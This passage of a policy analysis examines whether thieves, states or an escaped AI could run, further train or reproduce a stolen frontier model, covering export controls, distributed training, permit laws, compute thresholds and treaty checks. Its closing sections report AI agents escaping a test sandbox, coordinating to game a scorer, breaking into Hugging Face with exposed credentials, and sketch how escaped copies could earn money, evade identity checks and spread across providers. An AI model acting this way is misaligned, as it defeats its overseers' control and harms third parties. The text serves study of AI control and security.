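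A narrower rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows the centre will provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except those between approved parties.

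National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at the equivalent of about 758 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips could run about 7,600 copies of a stolen model, or train it on another 100 billion tokens in a little over two days. Repeating the full training run would take them about 50 years. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to run a stolen model and train it a little further, and targets the larger clusters they would need to reproduce it.

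The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. A company could use those same chips to train a language model, and an outsider might have trouble telling. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the rule will have little effect on existing contracts before February 2027.

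The legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had previously advised that selling computing time was not subject to export controls, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. The bureau now maintains that supplying chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023 if Chinese companies are a data centre's main users.

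Regardless of what the law allows, a state has good reason not to put stolen weights on rented machines, because the machines' owner or an intelligence agency might find them. It could instead rent machines abroad for its companies' ordinary business and reserve its domestic chips for the stolen model.

### Pooling scattered machines

A thief who can't assemble one large cluster might train on several small ones. Normally the chips in a training run share their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets them share far less often.

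Each site starts with the same weights and trains on different text for several hundred steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its weights have moved. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared weights:

new weights = old weights + s × average of (each site's weights − old weights)

Here s sets the size of the update. The full method also carries over part of the previous updates, which keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction. Every site then repeats the process from the new weights. In the original experiments, training on eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps matched ordinary training, though the models had at most 400 million weights.

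If each step takes 20 seconds for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, and a site sends two bytes per weight, sharing after every step means sending 2 terabytes every 20 seconds, or 800 gigabits a second. Sharing every 500 steps reduces this to 1.6 gigabits a second. Compressing each number to half a byte reduces it further to 0.4 gigabits a second, which an ordinary business connection can handle.

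Each site still has to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software stores extra numbers for calculating the updates. A model with a trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or at least 200 H100s, at every site. Researchers can split a model between sites, but this requires more communication. Results also tend to get worse as the number of sites grows.

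The largest published run of this kind by the spring of 2026 was Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet with a relative of DiLoCo. It has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, and close to the compute Thomson Reuters used to adapt Qwen. An earlier run, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 in 2024, used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the record rose eightfold in less than a year and a half.

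The gap is due at least as much to how few chips these projects could gather as to any limit of the method. A state with several large sites could connect them with its own fibre, so it would not need to restrict the data sent between them as much. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. ChinaTalk is probably wrong that network delays prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large training runs, because the companies could train at each overseas site separately and combine the results occasionally.

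Pooling would also help someone hide a large run. Fourteen sites just under the American threshold would together have more than 10,000 H100s. The November rule counts linked data centres together, even if the link is only digital, but officials would first have to discover that the sites were working on the same model.

### Who could do what

Almost anyone who could steal a model could also get the chips to run or adapt it. At about $3.50 per chip-hour, the rental price Zhou and colleagues used, 20 H100s would cost $50,000 a month and could run 200 copies. Another 100 billion tokens of training would cost about $150,000. Repeating the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run would cost $1.2 billion before any experiments, and the thief would have to find someone willing to rent out that many chips.

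China has enough chips for the larger job. A tenth of the chips inside the country, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, could finish the run in about 80 days if they were all given to one project. At OpenAI's ratio of experiments to final runs, the whole project would take a little over two years. Stolen methods would reduce that time, though slower Chinese chips would add to it.

Estimates for the other possible thieves are less reliable. Ho's comparison of company spending suggests that MiniMax and Zhipu had fewer than 120,000 H100-equivalents combined at the end of 2025. The figures for a smaller state and a criminal group are guesses based on what they could pay for and hide. A rich state on good terms with the United States could get many more chips than the table shows, while one under embargo might struggle to get 10,000.

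The times for reproduction cover only the final run, with today's methods, and would shrink each year as methods improve.

| Taker | Chips held or obtainable (H100-equivalents) | Running | Continuation | Reproduction | Succession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.8 million at home, perhaps 180,000 for one project | Yes | Yes | About 80 days | Possible, but hard to repeat as leaders' runs grow |
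| Leading AI company | More than 1 million | Yes | Yes | Weeks or less | Yes, with its own pipeline |
| Smaller AI company | Up to about 100,000 | Yes | Yes | 5 months or more | Possible with better methods, but slow |
| Smaller state | 1,000 to 10,000 | Yes | Yes | 4 to 40 years | Not without many more chips |
| Criminal group | 20 to 1,000 | Yes | On a small scale | 40 years or more | No |

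## Whether requiring government permission could stop the training run

Even if a thief has enough chips, the law might restrict how he uses them. Training authorisation is a legal requirement to get government permission before starting a training run above some threshold. Most AI laws and bills apply later, when a developer releases a model. Rules about release do little to stop a thief, who can use a stolen model or its successor without releasing either.

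### The law in December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union makes developers get permission before they train a model.

American policy is based on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

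Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't forbid licensing under another law, and no executive order could stop Congress from passing a licensing law. Two articles describe the provision more broadly. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says it rules out mandatory licensing, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* calls it a ban. Linklaters also points out that a president can repeal an order at any time. Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Biden's order had required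 developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but not to get permission for them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of large models to notify the European Commission, but they can carry on training without waiting for a reply. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4's training. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know before the run is over that the model will cross the threshold.

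Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to protect the model is probably the part of the Act that matters most for theft, because it applies before anyone has stolen the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

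All of this depends on the developer wanting to do business in Europe. The Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and most research and development before a product reaches the market. The Act would probably not apply to a foreign laboratory that trained a successor to a stolen model and kept the successor for its own use.

In Britain, Lord Holmes introduced a private member's bill, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would set up an AI Authority and make companies open their systems to accredited auditors, but it wouldn't require permission to train a model. Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

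### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal in Congress. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on "advanced" AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

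An advanced system is one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reports that integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by switching to integer arithmetic. During the pause, nobody would be allowed to train, modify or fine-tune such a system.

Press accounts differ on what developers would need permission for after the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* mentions only federal approval before deployment. But Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), which cites the bill's text and official summary, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* lists both the approval and the charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’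 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development.

These accounts are compatible. A company would first need a charter, then file a plan, and finally get approval to deploy the finished model. The bill would therefore require permission to train, at least in the sense that a company could not lawfully train without a charter. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reads it the same way. The accounts do not make clear whether the department could reject the plan for a particular run or would only receive it.

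Companies would have to give the department full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled. A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and its technology, and individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could get up to 20 years in prison.

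The bill had little chance when Sanders and Casar introduced it in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). The bill's prospects have improved but are still poor. Both versions are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats have not committed to the bill. Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

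### Other American proposals

Several narrower bills would let developers train without permission but allow the government to intervene later. The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. This is a reasonable way to spare small firms, but a small firm with a stolen model could be as dangerous as a large one.

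Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for mandatory testing at the Department of Energy before a powerful model goes on the market. Developers would have to take part if they started a training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department's plan for future oversight would also have to include proposals for monitoring hardware and cloud services, where it might notice a thief.

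Anthropic has drafted a bill of its own. Iran's Mehr News Agency, relaying reports by Reuters and Politico, says the bill would have independent evaluators periodically examine developers and their models. If they found an immediate danger, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model, but no official acting alone could suspend its development or use. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, and come from biological weapons, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

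| Measure | Status | Permission to train? | What brings a model or company under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | No, voluntary | Cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, but developers must notify the Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | Yes, through a company charter | 10²⁵ operations, or dangerous abilities |
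| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced | No, testing before release | 10²⁶ operations |
| Frontier Act | Introduced | No, but the commerce secretary could suspend development | The company's revenue and resources |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft | No, but a judge could halt a model | Imminent, large-scale harm |

The last three measures would do little about a model that someone had already copied. A judge can order Anthropic to switch off its own servers, but the order has no effect on a copy in another country. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make developers keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems, but it would have no effect on that copy either.

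### The case against permits

Opponents worry most about losing ground to China. Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Casar has said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Theft makes this objection stronger. In the earlier example, the thief and the leader use the same model, and the thief is six months of research behind. If a pause stopped the leader's progress while the thief continued at triple speed, the thief would catch up in two months. If a chip shortage reduced his speed-up to one and a half times, he would need four months. But a pause would also leave no newer model to steal and give the leader time to improve its security. Dean expects in *AI 2027* that those improvements would take about a year even with government help.

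Permits could also delay useful work. While waiting for a charter or a decision, a developer would use its chips for something else, such as serving customers, because leaving 100,000 of them idle would cost $8.4 million a day at $3.50 per chip-hour. The larger loss would therefore be whatever the new model could have done. Tom's Hardware reports that one person who replied to Ansari said he had terminal lung cancer and hoped AI-powered medical research would save him. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That only partly answers the concern, because some breakthroughs may need the models that the bill would delay.

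Another objection is that officials could misuse the power. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a single secretary could change the threshold each year, revoke charters and inspect every developer's systems. An administration could use these powers to punish a company it disliked or protect one it favoured. Large companies could also afford the lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones. Anthropic's draft reduces the risk of misuse by requiring a judge's approval, though Anthropic has an interest in limiting what regulators can do to it.

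Giving regulators full access creates another way for the weights to leak. If inspectors kept copies of several companies' models, a spy who broke into the department could take all of them at once. Inspectors could avoid this by testing models on the developers' own machines. The framework in the Federal Register at least makes government access subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements.

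Some people who worry about AI also have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. But the bill's supporters include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Whom a permit would bind

A permit requirement works best against a company with offices, customers and executives who fear prison. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, inspectors could demand to see an American developer's models. If the developer had bought stolen weights and trained them further, comparing its weights with the originals would probably reveal the theft, because further training usually changes most weights only slightly. If it had instead used the stolen model to help train a new one from random weights, the comparison would not reveal the theft, and inspectors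 would have to rely on records and witnesses.

Other thieves have less reason to care about a charter requirement. Breaking into a company's computers and stealing its secrets are already serious crimes, and someone willing to commit them is unlikely to apply for a charter. The requirement would give prosecutors another charge, but that would help only if they could identify and arrest the thief.

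Permit requirements would have no direct effect on governments, the thieves with the most chips, because a government can authorize its own training run. If the Chinese government stole a model, for example, it would decide who trained the successor, and American or European permit requirements would not apply to its laboratories in China.

Requiring government permission might have some indirect effect. A thief who doesn't own enough chips has to buy or rent them, and a data centre has to buy electricity. Even when a government can't reach the thief, it can require those suppliers to check what their customers are doing.

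### Checks on customers and electricity

To check a customer, a cloud company first finds out who is renting the chips, who owns the renting company and where the money comes from. It then monitors how much computing the customer uses, and reports anyone who passes a threshold or gives a false identity. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies do this for foreign customers who train large models. The November 2026 export rule described in the previous section depends on similar information, because the seller has to know who will use a data centre.

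The provider doesn't need to see the customer's code or data to estimate the largest training run he could have done. It can multiply the number of chips by the hours and their usable speed. On the earlier assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 40%) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours.

That is 10,000 H100s for a month, which would rent for about $24 million. Few customers spend that much, so a provider could look closely at each of them. But a customer could divide the work among ten providers, and each would see only a tenth of it unless they shared their records. Continuing to train the stolen model would be much harder to notice. Training it on another 100 billion tokens would cost about $150,000, and many ordinary customers have bills of that size.

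The number of chips a customer rents also doesn't show whether they are training a model or running one. The traffic between the chips is a better indication. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, whereas copies serving different users mostly work separately. Training through practice on graded tasks alternates between the two patterns, so it is harder to classify.

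Inspectors can learn even less about what the chips are doing from electricity use. The thief's 10,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, which a utility would notice, but an ordinary data centre can use as much. A cluster of 758 H100s, the threshold in the export rule, draws only about one megawatt. Power records can help inspectors find large sites they didn't know about, especially when combined with satellite pictures of cooling equipment, but someone would still have to find out what is running inside.

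### Checking where a chip is

Chips that a company sells legally to Malaysia might later turn up in Shenzhen. A location check would detect the move by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with the key and sends back. The signature proves which chip answered, and the delay sets a limit on how far away it is, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply takes t seconds, then

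distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 10 milliseconds. The chip can then be at most 1,500 kilometres away, a range that includes all of mainland Malaysia but no part of China. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow network could also make an honest owner fail the test, so operators would need several servers and repeated measurements.

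The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. The checks would make smuggling harder, but someone could defeat them by extracting the key from a chip in Malaysia and using it to sign replies there while the chip ran in China. If a chip stopped replying, the manufacturer would know, but the chip would keep working unless its design required regular permission to continue.

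Location checks would not affect Huawei's chips or older chips without the necessary features. They would also show nothing wrong if a Chinese company rented a cluster that really was in Malaysia. They would mainly make it harder to add to a secret stock of chips. A bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 would limit hardware more crudely, by halting the construction of new data centres. It would slow American developers, but would not affect data centres abroad or any that already exist.

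### What a FLOP threshold misses

Regulators like to count training compute because they can estimate it before a run starts. LawAI, a law and AI research group, compares compute thresholds to speed limits. There is no deep reason to set a limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66, but drivers and police need a number. LawAI also accepts that governments will have to update thresholds as technology changes.

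Most of the computing behind a stolen model was done before the theft. Thomson Reuters used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to adapt Qwen. If a rule requires permission at 10²⁵ FLOP and counts only new training, a thief could repeat that work 21 times before reaching the threshold.

Even heavy use of graded tasks might stay below the threshold. Generating the 13 trillion tokens of attempts in the earlier budget takes 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 7.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁵. That total is just over the threshold, but the project would stay below it if the rule counted only the training.

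Regulators could instead count the compute used in the original training toward the total. Any further training of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then be over the limit. The Sanders–Casar pause appears to work this way, since it forbids modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system and sets no minimum size for the change. This rule would cover further training of a stolen model, but it would also apply to a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a large open-weight model.

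As a compromise, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally place a developer's duties on someone who modifies a model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts the student, but also most thieves. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁶. The thief's 10,000 chips could train it for another 16 months before reaching that threshold.

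A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will take about 20 months.

The Sanders–Casar bill tries to address this by having the secretary adjust the threshold every year, but keeping up would mean regulating more and more people. If the compute needed for the same abilities falls threefold each year, the secretary would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ within three years to catch them. A project the size of Thomson Reuters's would then be over the limit. If it falls tenfold each year, the new threshold would be 10²². A single server with eight H100s could reach that in five weeks, and inspectors could not monitor every such server.

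### Defining models by what they can do

The alternative is to regulate models by their abilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train them, as Executive Order 14409 does. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as covered frontier models. A small model could therefore qualify if it were very good at hacking. Linklaters warns that developers may not know exactly where the threshold lies, because the tests are secret.

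The AI Act combines the two methods. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risks, but its developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Regulators can then use compute to choose which models to examine, and decide what to do about each one based on what they find.

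The Sanders–Casar bill goes further and names particular abilities. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Casar also told reporters that the bill bans "AI building AI". The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, describes the target as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans."

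A ban on that capacity would cover bootstrapping at any amount of compute, but it would be very hard to apply. Claude Opus 5.5 has already trained a small model with little human help in *Athanor*, and leading developers say that their models do a growing share of their research. A strict reading might therefore ban models already on sale. A looser reading would require a line between helping researchers and replacing them, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim that people were still in charge.

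*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human abilities. That wording would have addressed continuation, because it treated a model as dangerous if a little more training would make it so. The later press release leaves the wording out. Regulators would have had trouble proving that a model met this test anyway, since they would need to know what further training could achieve without doing the training themselves.

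Every definition of this kind has a timing problem. A regulator who has to approve a run in advance cannot test the model, which doesn't exist yet, and can only estimate what it will be able to do. Developers make such estimates from smaller models, but new abilities can still surprise them. With a cooperative developer, a regulator could approve the run in stages and test saved copies of the weights along the way. A thief would not submit his model for testing, though the authorities would at least know from the original developer's results how dangerous the model was when it was stolen.

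### Checking a treaty

A state can give itself permission, so only an agreement between states could limit its training runs. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Sanders compares such agreements to the nuclear treaties between Reagan and Gorbachev. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so his administration is unlikely to propose an agreement.

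Each side would want evidence that the other was keeping its promises, but would not want foreign inspectors to copy its own models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how this could work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. If one method failed or a government found a way around it, the others might still detect a violation.

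A monitoring device could record the data that passes between chips and lock the recording so that neither side could change it. Inspectors could later pick a short part of the run at random and have a secure computer, which both sides had examined, repeat the calculation. If the result matched the recording, the chips had probably done what their owner declared. The computer would report only whether they matched, so inspectors would never see the weights.

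Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify an agreement in this way, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. A treaty signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely mostly on inspections, informants and intelligence. Baker and colleagues also warn that the same tools could help a government abuse its power.

The harder task is finding chips that a government has not declared. By ChinaTalk's count, a tenth of the chips inside China could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 80 days, so finding 90% of them would not be enough. If inspectors found 99%, the remaining 18,000 chips would need more than two years to finish the run, which would give other countries much more time to notice. But even those chips could train a stolen model on another 100 billion tokens in a little over two hours.

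## Whether an escaped system could do it without a state behind it

Unlike a government that hides 18,000 chips from inspectors, a model that copied itself out of its developer's control would own no chips. It would have plenty of skilled labour but no money or legal identity. Before it could start the experiments and training runs that bootstrapping requires, it would need a copy of its weights on outside machines, chips to run them on, income to pay for the chips, and enough time before anyone noticed.

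### Getting a copy out

An agent that reaches the internet has usually not copied its weights there. The model runs on the developer's chips and sends commands to a sandbox, a separate computer that carries them out. If those commands get past the sandbox's limits, the agent can act on outside systems, but the model still runs on the developer's chips, so the agent stops when the developer stops running it.

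To exfiltrate itself, a model needs access to its weights file and a connection to send it through. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit a second, and about nine days at 10 megabits a second. Limits on uploads, like those OpenBrain introduces in *AI 2027*, therefore work against both spies and models trying to escape.

An escaped agent could also switch to a model that anyone can download. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need at least 35 H100s to run. Switching would avoid the theft, but the system would then be only as capable as the open model.

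### What the chips would cost

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. At the $3.50 assumed earlier, every cost below would be 40% higher. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 10,000 chips four years, or 347 million chip-hours, and would cost about $870 million. The other jobs use the assumptions of the earlier budget.

| Job | Cost |
|---|---|
| Renting one machine with eight chips | $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month |
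| Running 200 copies on 20 chips | $50 an hour, or $36,500 a month |
| Training on another 100 billion tokens | $104,000 |
| Further training on the scale of Thomson | $800,000 |
| Generating 13 trillion tokens of practice and training on them | $32 million |
| Repeating the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run | $870 million |
| The same run, plus experiments at OpenAI's ratio | $9 billion |

A machine with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold a trillion-weight model at half a byte per weight and run about 45 copies of it at once. Running the machine for a year costs $175,000, roughly what one software engineer earns in the United States. Agent-3, at ten terabytes, would need at least 125 H100s and $2.7 million a year.

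Continuation is also affordable for anyone with a modest income, though it would still require a source of practice tasks and graders. Reproduction costs as much as a large company's project. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, the final run would cost $290 million a year from now and just under $100 million the year after. If they cut it tenfold a year, the run would cost $87 million and then $9 million. An escaped model that survived for two years might therefore be able to afford a run it couldn't afford at first, but the result would only match a model that was by then two years old.

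### How large a population could grow

The worrying possibility is that escaped copies could earn more than they cost. They could then rent more chips, run more copies and earn still more. If the system pays its rent a month in advance and spends all its income on chips, then

chips next month = chips this month × (income per chip ÷ rent per chip).

Starting from 20 chips, the time to reach 10,000 depends heavily on that ratio.

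| Income as a multiple of rent | Time to grow from 20 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.5 | 15 months |
| 2 | 9 months |

The population shrinks if it earns less than its rent. Shutdowns have the same effect as lower income. If cloud providers and police closed a third of the machines each month, a population that earned 1.5 times its rent would stay the same size.

In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of *AI 2027*, the first escaped systems appear in mid-2026, after somebody releases capable open models, and grow to about 100,000 instances by November. Of these, 70% pursue income, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, and 3% have destructive goals. After Agent-2 leaks in early 2027, the population reaches about a million. At 25 cents per copy per hour, 100,000 copies would cost $219 million a year and a million would cost $2.2 billion. The smaller population would also need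 10,000 chips, as many as the thief in the earlier budget had. So even if it grew as the scenario describes, its training run would still take four years, as the thief's would.

An escaped system would probably struggle to raise that much money. Honest work would probably leave a thin margin, because the developer sells the same or better labour and has cheaper chips. Fraud and extortion could bring in far more per copy, but victims would complain and the police would have a trail to follow. Income per copy would also fall as the number of copies grew, because each source of income is limited. A population of copies earning $1 billion a year in total could rent about 46,000 chips. Using all of them for training would repeat the large run in ten and a half months, but would leave no chips for the work that pays the rent.

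Training a large model would also make an escaped system harder to hide. Copies can run on small machines scattered among many providers under many names, and a population like that is hard to eliminate because shutting down one machine leaves the rest working. But training a trillion-weight model takes at least 200 H100s at each site, even with methods that let distant sites work together. A provider can notice a customer renting clusters of that size much more easily than one renting a single machine, especially if the law requires checks on large customers.

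The system could avoid rent by using chips in computers it had broken into. An anonymous website, *Rogue AI Agent Tracker*, describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself from machine to machine and used the graphics chips it found for its own reasoning. Outside a test network, however, owners might notice that their chips had become slow, and few ordinary companies have enough chips for a leading model.

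### Tests of the separate skills

Britain's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, to test the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying weights, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running. None of the five leading models in the original study posed a credible threat. They could start machines at a cloud provider and copy weights from systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would keep running.

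Scores then rose quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 task families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

The Institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row without being caught. If each of four steps worked 60% of the time, all four would work only 13% of the time. But ten independent attempts would give a 75% chance of at least one success, so the odds depend heavily on whether the first failure exposes the system.

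At the time, the Institute considered real-world success unlikely and had no evidence that models tried to replicate unprompted. Its results cover models released up to October 2025, and several stronger generations have come out since. The July 2026 incident is more recent, though it tested only some of the same skills.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.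 About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score rather than to escape. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed.

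The official accounts don't report any self-exfiltration or bootstrapping. OpenAI's technical report lists credentials, four private code repositories and limited internal data among what the agents took from Hugging Face. It doesn't describe the agents copying model weights or doing any training. This omission is weaker evidence than a finding that investigators had looked for copied weights and ruled out copying.

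Outside investigators couldn't settle the matter either. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review didn't cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure during that break-in. An independent check for copied weights would be most useful for that period. OpenAI has since quarantined the research model's weights and is tightening access to weights generally, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which would be sensible whether or not anything had been copied.

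The incident does show how long a large group of agents could go unstopped. They regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came on 19 July. Staff had seen warning signs in May and June but hadn't understood how serious they were. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work that used the research model's family, but it found another version still in use six days later. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the new system knowing what had happened.

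OpenAI supplied the agents' computing throughout, so they never had to pay for chips. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Partly for that reason, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. A group of escaped copies would have to survive this kind of interruption.

When the agents tried to register accounts, Hugging Face rejected some of the attempts as coming from bots. The agents made more progress with credentials that other people had accidentally exposed. This suggests that an escaped system might get around identity checks by using someone else's account, at least until the owner noticed. Renting thousands of chips on a stolen account would be harder to hide, because the owner would get the bill.

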